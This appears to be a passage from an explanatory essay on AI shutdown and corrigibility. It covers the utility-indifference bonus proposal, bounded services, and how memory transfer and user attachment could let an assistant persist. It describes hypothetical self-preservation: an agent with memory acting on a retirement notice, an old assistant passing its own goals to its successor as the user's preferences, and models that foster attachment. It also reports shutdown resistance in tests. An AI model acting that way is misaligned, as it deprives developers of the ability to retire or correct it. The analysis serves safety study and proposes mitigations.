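One proposed solution gives the agent a bonus when somebody presses the button, equal to what the agent loses by shutting down. Here the bonus is 10 − 1 = 9. Both outcomes are then worth 10, so the agent has no reason to disable the button. But it also has no reason to keep the button working. If maintenance reduces the agent's total by 1, the agent gets 10 by neglecting the button and 9 by maintaining it. Soares and colleagues show that an agent with this kind of bonus plans as if nobody will ever press the button. They also want a corrigible agent to pass its willingness to shut down on to any new agents it builds. None of the proposals they examined met all their requirements.

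These arguments apply most directly to an agent that chooses actions by calculating how well they serve a fixed goal. Current language models learn from examples and feedback, and nobody assigns them a numerical value for finishing a project. Training might teach them to accept shutdown, as it teaches them to refuse some requests. Some models have resisted shutdown in artificial test scenarios, though the results depend heavily on the instructions and the setting.

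Drexler's bounded services also avoid much of the problem, because a translation service whose goal ends with the current document gains nothing from existing next month. A personal assistant that accumulates goals extending over years could gain from continuing to exist, and it may also have more opportunity to act on those goals. An always-on agent with access to email could read its developer's retirement notice 30 days before the shutdown. Its memory would also let it continue a plan from one session to the next, which would be much harder for a frozen model.

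Memory transfer could give the old system an approved way to influence the new one. With copy-and-paste import, the old assistant writes the summary that its successor reads. An assistant trying to preserve its goals could list those goals as the user's preferences. Exporting the original records instead would avoid relying on its summary, although any notes the old assistant wrote earlier would still need checking.

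Selection can also preserve a system that has no goal of its own, as it did with Shkolnikov's controllers. If developers delay retirement for the models whose users protest most, they favour models that make people attached to them. GPT-4o's return for six months is one small example. Developers could reduce this effect by setting retirement dates at release and extending them only when users can name a task that no available substitute does well.
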